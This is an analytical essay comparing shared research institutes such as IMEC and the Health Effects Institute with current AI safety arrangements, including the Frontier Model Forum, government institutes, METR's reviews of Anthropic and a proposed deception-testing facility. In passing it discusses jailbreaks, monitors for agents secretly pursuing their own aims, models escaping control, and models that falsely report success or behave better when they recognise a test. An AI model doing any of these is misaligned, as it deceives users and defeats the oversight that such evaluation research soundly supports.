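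The SGC is a weaker test than HEI of whether a shared institute will publish results its sponsors dislike, because a protein's shape rarely embarrasses the company that asked for it. HEI's sponsors have more to fear from its findings, so HEI has stricter rules about who may sit on its board and who may evaluate its studies.

### The price of publishing everything

Unlike IMEC, neither body can sell a firm exclusive rights to a result or use a stock of private patents and know-how to attract partners to its next programme. HEI has to persuade its sponsors that the next five years of research will be worth paying for, even though they could read the last five years' reports without contributing. Its income in 2025 was roughly a hundredth of IMEC's, which is enough partly because universities do the research in their own laboratories. A shared institute that had to buy its own expensive machines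 would struggle to cover the cost if it gave all its results away.

In return, HEI gained credibility with people who distrusted its sponsors. Few environmentalists would have trusted a reanalysis of the Harvard data by a carmaker, and few companies one by the EPA. The SGC's work became widely used, including by scientists and small firms that could not have afforded a licence.

HEI was independent but had no power to demand data. It could test the two air pollution studies only because Harvard and the Cancer Society agreed to open their records. An institute that studied AI companies' private models would face the same limit unless a law gave it access.

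## How rival AI labs share safety research now

AI labs could share safety infrastructure such as test suites that measure what a model can do, secure facilities where outsiders can examine it, computing power for outside researchers, and records of incidents. As of December 2026, the leading labs share some of this through a body they run themselves. They also let two government institutes and a few independent evaluators study their models.

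No shared AI body has equipment that attracts firms the way IMEC's pilot line does. The scarcest resource in AI safety research is access to the labs' private models, and each lab controls access to its own.

### Levels of model access

Model access means what an outside researcher may do with a lab's model. The table sets out the main levels.

| What the outsider can do | Who can do it |
|---|---|
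| Send questions to a released model and study the answers | Anyone |
| Test a model before release, or with its safeguards removed | The British and American government institutes, by agreement with the lab |
| Read the lab's internal evidence about risk | METR, an independent evaluator, for its October 2026 review of Anthropic |
| Work inside the lab with its employees' tools | Six METR employees at Anthropic |
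| Examine the model's internal workings | Anyone, if the lab has published the model; otherwise only people the lab allows |

A researcher who can only send questions to a model may discover that it gives dangerous answers, but will find it harder to learn why a model gives safe ones. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that a lab's training may have taught a model only to do well on tests of good behaviour. To check this, an outsider would need to know how the lab trained the model, which is usually a commercial secret.

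The levels have no strict order. Someone who reads internal documents can learn about a model's training without running it. A government tester may run a model for weeks and learn little about how the lab supervises its own use of the model.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs' own shared body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members when he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

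"Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy such models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, are not members.

The Forum is a members' consortium, because members' fees pay for it and members' representatives oversee it, according to its *Our mission*. American tax law classes it as a business association rather than a charity, though it does not lobby. It has nothing on the scale of Sematech's production line and hundreds of technical staff.

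The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one director from each member.

| Member | Director | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of global AI and machine learning, Amazon Web Services |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of global affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Head of frontier policy and public affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI policy and governance |
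| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of national security policy |

At least four of the Forum's six board members work in policy or public affairs, and none has a title that suggests running a research team. Such a board is well placed to agree on common practices, which is most of what the Forum does, but it would be unusual for a laboratory. The member firms do send technical staff, including security experts, to the Forum's working groups.

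The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, less than a quarter of the Health Effects Institute's income. In those years it spent between 55 and 61 percent of its budget on programmes and most of the rest on administration. The Forum gives no staff number in the report, but $3 million would pay for perhaps a dozen specialists.

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's output is guidance. Its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports at the end of July 2026. Some explain how a lab can decide in advance what it will do if a model becomes dangerous, and others cover biological risks, computer security and assessments by outsiders. In a brief from March 2025, the Forum proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests. Labs would publish some results, share others only with trusted experts, and keep the rest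 to themselves.

Its newest product is a shared scale for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out cyberattacks. A jailbreak is a repeatable trick for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

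A shared scale for rating jailbreaks would let a lab fix the worst ones first and compare its findings with a rival's, but only if different people give the same jailbreak similar scores. The Frontier Model Forum says in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* that it will keep testing whether they do. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

### What the members tell one another

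In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to warn one another about three kinds of problem: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; attempts to break into or manipulate their models; and dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or acting without human control.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, information about security flaws and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare test data and guidance on questions that could serve either research or an attack. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier labs.

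Labs have good reason to share jailbreaks, since a trick that works on one model may work on a rival's, and warning others does the sender little harm. A lab has more to lose by telling competitors that its model deceived its staff or can do something theirs cannot. The Forum's update includes no count of what each member contributed, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share these more sensitive findings as readily as jailbreaks, or whether some mostly receive information.

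The agreement also is not a public record of incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats these as three separate tools and warns that combining them could produce something too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight. This seems right. The agreement serves security engineers, who need the details of a new jailbreak quickly and in private, while regulators and researchers want a consistent record of what went wrong over several years.

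Competition law also limits cooperation between labs, as it did between American chipmakers before 1984. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on which security information rivals may exchange under competition and export control law. He argued that strengthening existing channels would be quicker and more effective than building new institutions. He has an interest in that argument because he runs one of those channels, the Forum. But the Forum did take more than a year and a half to get its first agreement signed, which supports his point about speed.

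### The AI Safety Fund

The labs also pay for outside research through a $12 million fund set up in late 2023. The Forum's four founding companies contributed, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

| Round | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First, from April 2024 | 12 | $4 million |
| Second, November 2025 | 11 | More than $5.2 million |

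The two rounds total about $9.2 million, or roughly $400,000 per recipient. The Forum gives a higher figure for research funding, more than $10 million, perhaps because it also makes some grants directly. By either count, the fund had less than $3 million left. The Forum plans to spend this on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles. The fund will presumably close after that unless the donors add more.

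One grant helped SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, build a test of 322 questions, many with photographs, on fixing problems in virus experiments. A high score suggests that a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons and was withholding them until reviewers had checked whether publishing them would be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* also lists Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims. These "black box" monitors judge an agent without looking at its internal workings.

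Researchers can do much of this work with ordinary access to a model. The grants pay for tests that any lab can use, and the virology test is already available to safety teams, regulators and academics. But a grant does not by itself require a lab to show the researcher anything private.

The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, originally managed the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The Forum made the second round of awards. The labs' representatives thus oversee the body that decides who gets money to study the labs' products. The Health Effects Institute avoids this by keeping sponsors off its board. An applicant could reasonably wonder whether the Forum would turn down a project that might embarrass a member, though nothing suggests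 that it has.

### The British and American government institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, building on a government taskforce that had initial funding of £100 million. The United States opened an institute of the same name inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

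Both institutes depend on the labs' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test important new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to review models for national security before public release, according to a Guardian article that Meserole cites. Meserole describes such channels as voluntary and bilateral. As with IMEC's contracts, a lab can sign up without waiting for its rivals to agree on terms.

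Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had let both institutes test versions of its systems with different levels of safeguards, including none. This helps testers measure what a model can do separately from how well the safeguards stop it.

The British institute also builds its own tests and publishes some of the results. In April 2026 it reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a complex cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the institute had designed. This was a public finding about one company's named product, whereas the Forum's guidance is mostly about methods.

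Britain also pays for outside research. In July 2025 its institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million programme on keeping AI systems under human control. The project offers grants of up to £1 million and computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Anthropic was among the other backers, so taxpayers do not provide all of this money either.

Government institutes can be neutral between labs because they have no models to sell, but they are less protected from politics. CAISI belongs to the same department that ended Natcast's funding, and a new minister in either country could change what its institute studies. A lab could also refuse to renew its agreement, though it might not want to offend a government that regulates it and buys its products.

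### METR's review of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews labs' arguments that their models are safe. Its work with Anthropic shows how much the terms of access matter.

METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts both with and without the passages it planned to remove before publication.

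Anthropic's report of August 2026 was much longer. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, it runs to 186 pages and covers three dangers: AI that speeds up AI research, AI that helps with chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

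Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that claim for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

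Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders read private evidence, even when they run no tests of their own.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or cut any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and altered no conclusions.

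### More access, less published evidence

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give METR what it calls employee-like access. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment, desks in its offices and use of its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it did.

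On 5 November, METR published its first results from a high-access assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

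This time the public saw much less of the evidence. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

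The October review drew on one document and omitted nothing, while the November assessment drew on extensive private data and had to omit most of its best evidence. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and research speed is an unusually sensitive subject for a company with rivals. But the closer an evaluator gets to a lab's real work, the more of what it learns will be useful to a competitor. IMEC's partners accept such secrecy because they want the results for themselves. The public cannot read METR's private evidence, so it has to trust METR's judgement.

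In early 2026, METR also ran a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might start operating outside the companies' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed no information important to its conclusions, other than the removals it discloses. The pilot is the closest any of the four companies has come to sharing an evaluator the way chipmakers share IMEC.

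### Who can end METR's access?

METR relies on donations. By 2025 it had a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits from them. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's income seems to meet that standard, but the companies provide its access to their models.

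Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. As evidence of this closeness, Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

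METR's published work suggests some independence from Anthropic. METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, which an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. Friendship could still make METR gentler, and nobody outside can measure that. A team of six is also small for a company whose AI agents do a large amount of work every day.

Gyges is most convincing about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave, with some damage to its reputation. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, but Anthropic still controls access under them.

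### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six. The White House task force that oversees the Accord adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

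The Accord set no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies and the task force agreed on some dates at a meeting on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
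| End of January 2027 | Bring in basic internal standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

The controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

Anthropic was ahead of the first deadline. Besides METR, it had brought in SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Safety Fund, to which Anthropic contributed, had given money for SecureBio's virology test. The connection is distant, but it shows how few organisations have the expertise and no link to the labs.

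The commitment to hire auditors is voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will choose its own auditor. None of the five dated commitments requires the auditors to use the same methods or publish their findings, so a company could meet every deadline without the public learning anything about its models.

Even a determined auditor would have trouble knowing what to check. Accountants check a company's books against settled rules, but Cotra argues that AI labs do not yet make standard safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If each auditor uses a different method, their reports will be of little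 use for comparing the labs' safety.

The law could also require outside evaluation. Several bills before the US Congress would have the government evaluate frontier models, but none had passed by early December.

### Who performs which function?

The table compares the arrangements on the five questions and then lists the four kinds of shared infrastructure. A researcher with a new way to detect deception still has no shared facility for testing it on several labs' private models. Researchers also cannot consult an incident record to which all the labs contribute.

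| | Frontier Model Forum | Government institutes | METR | Auditors under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs? | Its six members | The British and American governments | Its own board and managers | The audit firms, but each lab chooses its own |
| Who pays? | Members; charities also gave to the fund | Mainly taxpayers | Donors | Presumably each lab |
| Who owns the scarce equipment or knowledge? | The labs | The labs own the models; the institutes own their tests | The labs own the models and data | The labs |
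| Who may use the results? | Members use the private warnings; everyone can use the guidance | The institutes and the lab; everyone, once published | Everyone, except for what a lab removes | No common rule |
| Who may publish them? | The Forum | The institutes, within their agreements | METR, subject to a lab's redactions | No common rule |
| Test suites | Pays for some | Yes | Yes | No common suite |
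| Secure facility where outside researchers can examine private models | No | No | No | No |
| Computing power for outside researchers | Only what a grant can buy | Britain, through grants | No | No |
| Incident record open to outside researchers | No | No | No | No |

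## Would a neutral institute serve AI safety research better than a consortium?

People have proposed many shared bodies for AI safety research. One would cost about $12 million a year and use no private models, while another would cost 35 billion euros over three years.

### Published proposals

One recurring proposal is a "CERN for AI", modelled on the physics laboratory that European governments fund together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an AI Safety Project of this kind, which would recruit leading experts and get access to models through agreements with the main developers. Governments could also share the work of running it with others. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposed a multilateral institute with a laboratory at an established university.

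ICFG, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European AI laboratory that would cost 35 billion euros. That is nearly ten times IMEC's operating income each year, mainly because the laboratory would need enough computing power to compete with companies. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the two rival powers should back one laboratory together. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) discuss how to design an international one in *A Joint International AI Lab*. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that a CERN for AI lacks support because there is no detailed plan that suits companies and countries.

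Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, prefers Sematech as a model. In The Fulcrum's *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, he calls for a consortium that would use private money, share its results widely and close once it had done its job. It would develop tests for AI models but also try to make AI more capable, so it would not be purely a safety body.

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a $12 million institute where about 14 resident scholars would study how companies and governments behave. This research does not require access to private models.

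In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body like FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds to police stockbrokers under government supervision. Labs would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of offering them in the United States (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

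In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to launch their own body by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs had wanted federal oversight, but that a draft White House order failed to win enough support. In October, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the Director of National Intelligence might let the industry set up such a body.

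| Proposal | Who would govern it | Money | Access to private models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | An international body that could include companies and civil society | On the scale of CERN | By agreement with leading developers |
| European CERN for AI | A body that balances quick decisions with democratic oversight | 35 billion euros over three years | It would have its own computing power |
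| Sematech for AI | A voluntary consortium | Private capital | Not specified |
| Wallsten's institute | Its own independent board | About $12 million a year, from an endowment | None |
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry body under government supervision | Industry | Up to 30 days before release |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Presumably the labs | It would set standards for tests before release |

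None of these proposals recommends IMEC's arrangement, in which rivals buy research from an institute through separate contracts, so any case for copying it in AI safety is an inference from how it has worked for chips. IMEC once planned to extend its contracts to medical research. Leten and colleagues report that it meant to team up with a life sciences institute, since its own expertise was in electronics.

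### Who owns the scarce equipment?

IMEC has leverage over its clients because they lose access to its pilot line if they leave. An AI safety institute would have less leverage, because the AI labs own the models and most of the computing power, and would keep them after leaving.

A neutral institute could not study a private model without the owner's permission, however many chips it bought. According to CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, a European laboratory would probably need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026, though an institute that only tested models would need far fewer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests offering access to advanced chips as a reason to join international AI institutions. This might attract countries that lack chips, but not the American labs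 that already have them.

An institute could still build up knowledge that no single lab has, through comparable results from several labs and staff who have examined all their models. It could develop its methods on published models, such as those from Meta, and then ask the labs for access to their private ones. The labs might eventually work with the institute to get this knowledge, as chipmakers work with IMEC partly for its background IP.

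The institute would need secure access long before then. Nguyen and colleagues point out that labs now grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. They propose a single agreement covering several years of both funding and access, including access to models that a lab uses only internally, so that the lab could not quietly withdraw either. *Two labs urge a slowdown as the power to check spreads* (Linford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive pledged permanent access for outside evaluators, but a pledge is easier to drop than a contract. Without long contracts or a law, the comparison with IMEC fails on this point.

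### Who gains from safety findings?

IMEC's partners pay for technology that they can use in their products and that outsiders cannot easily get. A good test for deception would help every lab, including those that had not paid for it, and much of the benefit would go to the public.

Suppose a research project costs $50 million and would save each of five labs $20 million in expected losses. If all five share the cost, each pays $10 million and ends up $10 million ahead. A lab that refuses to pay ends up $20 million ahead, as long as the other four still fund the project. But if three refuse, the remaining two must pay $25 million each for a benefit of $20 million, and the research does not happen.

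Albert (2025), in *Ethics Nexus*, proposes a charitable research hub that would reward labs for contributing. According to *An International Collaborative Hub for Advancing AI Safety*, members could move between tiers depending on how much valuable research they shared, and the public would get edited summaries. This would discourage freeloading, but it might also keep safety methods from a new lab with little to offer.

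Labs might also have reasons to pay for research that everyone can read. Carmakers fund the Health Effects Institute partly because few people would believe their own studies of exhaust. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* suggests that insurers and investors could push AI companies towards outside audits even if governments do not. A lab that needed a credible result to get insurance might pay for the research even if its rivals could read the methods for free.

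*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warned that a shared institute might also lead labs to do less safety research of their own, and suggested involving the labs' researchers through joint appointments. Sematech probably led its members to cut their own research, though part of the cut came from no longer duplicating work. Repeating a safety test is less wasteful than repeating chip research, because one lab may find what another missed. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 to look for blind spots in their own evaluations, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*.

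### Should a lab be able to hide a bad result?

Suppliers could bring unfinished materials to IMEC because their rivals would not see the results. This secrecy carried little risk, since the suppliers' customers were chipmakers that could run their own tests, and a poor insulator would mostly just ruin wafers. Few of an AI lab's customers can test whether its model lies when it has a reason to. If an institute told only the lab that its model had failed, the lab could release the model anyway, and the institute's staff could not warn anyone.

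Some secrecy could be useful, because a lab may submit a risky model earlier if it does not expect bad publicity, and a detailed account of a failure could help criminals. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing ratings, giving the lab confidential findings and classifying the details of dangerous abilities. They would define these levels at the start, because governments tend to classify more when the limits are vague. Their plan seems safer than IMEC's rule, since the public would at least learn that a model had done badly.

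It is less clear that labs would accept a neutral institute. A deception score would count against one company, unlike most of the Health Effects Institute's findings, and that company's customers could switch to a rival. A closer precedent is METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the criticism and did not, but that was one company's choice about one review.

### Can a slow institute keep up?

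IMEC's shared programmes work 3 to 8 years ahead of the market, but AI models change within months. The Health Effects Institute took about three years to recheck the two air pollution studies. An AI report that took as long would probably describe a model that few people still used.

Some safety research should stay useful longer than any one model. A method for detecting lies from a model's internal workings might also work on its successors, though researchers would have to check. An institute could plan such research over several years and still run tests in weeks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that certifying a model at a single moment means little when the model keeps changing. They would instead certify how a lab tests and monitors its models.

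IMEC has also separated shared from private work by whether it touches a firm's core business, and this may suit AI better than separating it by years to market. Labs could share ways of catching deception in a model about to go on sale but keep their training methods private. The line would not always be clear. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* warned that joint safety research could spread technology with dangerous uses, and Anthropic removed some of METR's evidence because it might have helped competitors move faster.

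An institute that signs a separate contract with each lab could begin with one or two labs instead of waiting for all of them to agree, which would help in a fast-moving field.

### Where could it be?

Belgium had no large chipmaker to protect, whereas the leading AI labs are concentrated in the United States and China, whose governments treat AI as a matter of national power. Wallsten quotes President Trump calling dominance in AI "a national security imperative" and recommends keeping an institute away from political capitals. Even America's allies might hesitate to accept the verdicts of an American body that the industry paid for, as Nguyen and colleagues expect.

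Singapore is in some ways like Belgium. In Wancore's *Singapore’s Vision for AI Safety Bridges the US-China Divide*, the MIT scientist Max Tegmark says that Singapore gets along with both East and West and does not expect to build human-level AI itself. But IMEC gave up its Chinese partners because it needed American machines and clients, and an institute in Singapore would depend just as heavily on American models. If it held unreleased models from every leading lab, it would also be an obvious target for spies, and the US government would want a say in who worked there.

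Some of the international proposals would create a competitor instead of a neutral institute. Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that a partnership of what they call AI bridge powers could build frontier models and protect its members' sovereignty. The partnership might succeed, but Google and OpenAI would have reason to distrust it because it would compete with them, just as Intel would have reason to distrust IMEC if IMEC sold chips.

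An institute serving American labs and their allies would be easier to create. It could still be neutral between Google and OpenAI, as IMEC is between Intel and Samsung, but it would do little to reassure the American and Chinese governments about each other's models.

### Money and reputation

IMEC has had four decades to earn its clients' trust and still gets a baseline grant from Flanders, while a new AI institute would start with neither. Wallsten thinks every obvious home for one has a weakness. The US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and industry-funded bodies tend to drift towards consensus.

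Wallsten's solution is an endowment that donors cannot take back. If the endowment paid out 4 percent a year, an annual budget of $12 million would require $300 million at the start, and a testing facility costing $40 million a year would require $1 billion. That is a lot to give an organisation with no track record. An endowed institute can also go on doing poor work for years, whereas Flanders reviews IMEC before each five-year agreement.

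A new body can gain some reputation from the people who run it. The Health Effects Institute chose Archibald Cox as its first chair, and the labs planning the Standards Authority have considered several well-known figures for chief executive. Well-known leaders don't protect a body against ordinary misfortune, such as the closure that left the labs' own Frontier Model Forum running the AI Safety Fund. A new institute would probably do best to start small, as IMEC did with 70 staff, and produce one test that several labs find useful.

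### The case for an institute

The best reason to prefer an institute is that it would survive disagreements like the one that drove three firms out of Sematech. An institute would still have its staff, tests and records if a lab left, and it could sign a contract with another lab without asking the other labs.

A neutral institute would also be more open to newcomers than a consortium. Established members of a consortium could adopt standards that they already met but that a new competitor could not afford to meet. An institute has no product to protect from that competitor and would gain a client by letting it in. It could also use separate contracts to set different terms for a lab that publishes its models and one that keeps them private.

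An institute that depends on the labs' fees may try to please them. Nguyen and colleagues compare this danger to the one faced by credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debts they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit, so that no assessor would take money directly from the company it examined. This might also reduce concerns about competition law, because the labs would not manage the money themselves. They could still cut their contributions together, so the institute would also need some public or charitable money.

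Another danger of separate contracts is that each lab could insist on disclosing no more than its most secretive rival does. Chip firms can accept unequal terms because any harm falls on the firms themselves, but in AI the public could be harmed, so every contract should include the same minimum access.

### The case for a consortium

Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that labs can share expertise in more depth and make firmer commitments by working together directly than by going through an intermediary. They could pool computing power for safety tests and tell one another about accidents and near misses. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models without an institute.

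A lab may also disclose a near miss sooner to rivals that have promised to do the same than to an institute that might publish it. When the same trick works on several companies' models, a private warning that day helps them more than a careful report the next month.

A consortium's members are also more likely to use the results. Engineers who help design a test can change how their lab trains its next model, while an outside report may go unread. Sematech's engineers similarly took what they had learned back to their own factories.

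Labs can also stop work on a dangerous model, which an institute cannot do. Felstead lists an agreement to pause development as one possible form of cooperation. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies agreed to one, and he replied "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

An agreement among rival labs to delay their products might break competition law, because the labs may look like a cartel. Felstead wants legislation or official guidance to protect genuine safety cooperation. The protection would need limits, or labs could describe any convenient delay as a safety measure.

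The comparison with Sematech is weakest when the consortium has to judge products. Sematech's members wanted to know if a toolmaker's machine was unreliable because they were going to buy it, whereas members of an AI consortium would be judging products they planned to sell. Self-interest would encourage them to share warnings and fixes, but discourage them from announcing that a member's model was unsafe.

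### Would either give the labs respectable cover?

Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation was not enough for AI, as Stan reported. A lab could join a consortium, attend its meetings and still release whatever it liked. A neutral institute could provide even better cover, because people would trust its name more. If the institute kept poor test results secret, a lab with a dangerous model could truthfully say that independent experts had tested it.

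The institute could make this harder by publishing a list, for each model, of what its staff had examined, what the lab had refused to show them and which faults remained. Contracts could forbid a lab from advertising the tests without linking to that list. Some customers would still see only the institute's name, but journalists and competitors would read the list.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the main obstacles to AI safety are a lack of enforcement and political will, and that governments should first agree a treaty with clear limits and then create a body to verify it. If that is right, neither an institute nor a consortium would solve the main problem. But inspectors would need reliable tests, and researchers have no settled way to measure the dangers of a frontier model. Shared research would be a distraction if governments used it as a reason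 to delay a treaty.

### Dividing the work

A consortium seems better at sharing warnings and applying results, and an institute at judging models, so combining them makes sense. Nguyen and colleagues would split the work three ways:

| Work | Who pays or does it |
|---|---|
| Defining what counts as "safe" and "tested" | Bodies that take no money from AI companies |
| Building shared testing tools | The labs pay, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation |
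| Evaluating models | Public-interest institutions, such as the research organisation RAND working with a civil-rights group |

This goes further than the Health Effects Institute, whose separate committees both depend partly on industry money. It would also be harder to coordinate, and if the tools turned out too crude for the standards, each organisation could blame another.

IMEC's plan for medical research offers another way to divide the work. According to Leten and colleagues, each of the two institutes would own what researchers developed at its site, except that results to which visitors contributed would be jointly owned. An AI institute might likewise develop general methods at its own site and send staff to study private models inside the labs. But if ownership depended on location, each lab would own the results about its own model, so the contracts would have to reserve those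 results for the institute.

### A facility for testing deception

Suppose four labs, A to D, each pay $10 million a year for a shared facility that tests whether models deceive their users. Its staff give each model 1,000 tasks in which the truth would disappoint the user. In one task, they ask the model to repair a program it cannot fix, then ask whether it succeeded. They know it failed, so they can count false claims. They also examine the models' internal workings, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

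A's model makes false claims in 2 percent of the tasks, B's in 3 percent, C's in 4 percent and D's in 15 percent. With 1,000 tasks each, chance could easily explain the difference between A and B, but not the gap between D and the others.

IMEC's classes, R0 to R2, cover most of what the facility would produce, but they include no class for urgent hazards.

| Under IMEC's rules | Who owns it? | Who may read it? | Who decides on publication? |
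|---|---|---|---|
| General methods, such as the tasks and scoring | The institute, jointly with any lab whose staff helped | Labs whose contracts include them | The institute, within its contracts |
| Results for one model | The institute and that lab | The institute and that lab | In effect, that lab |
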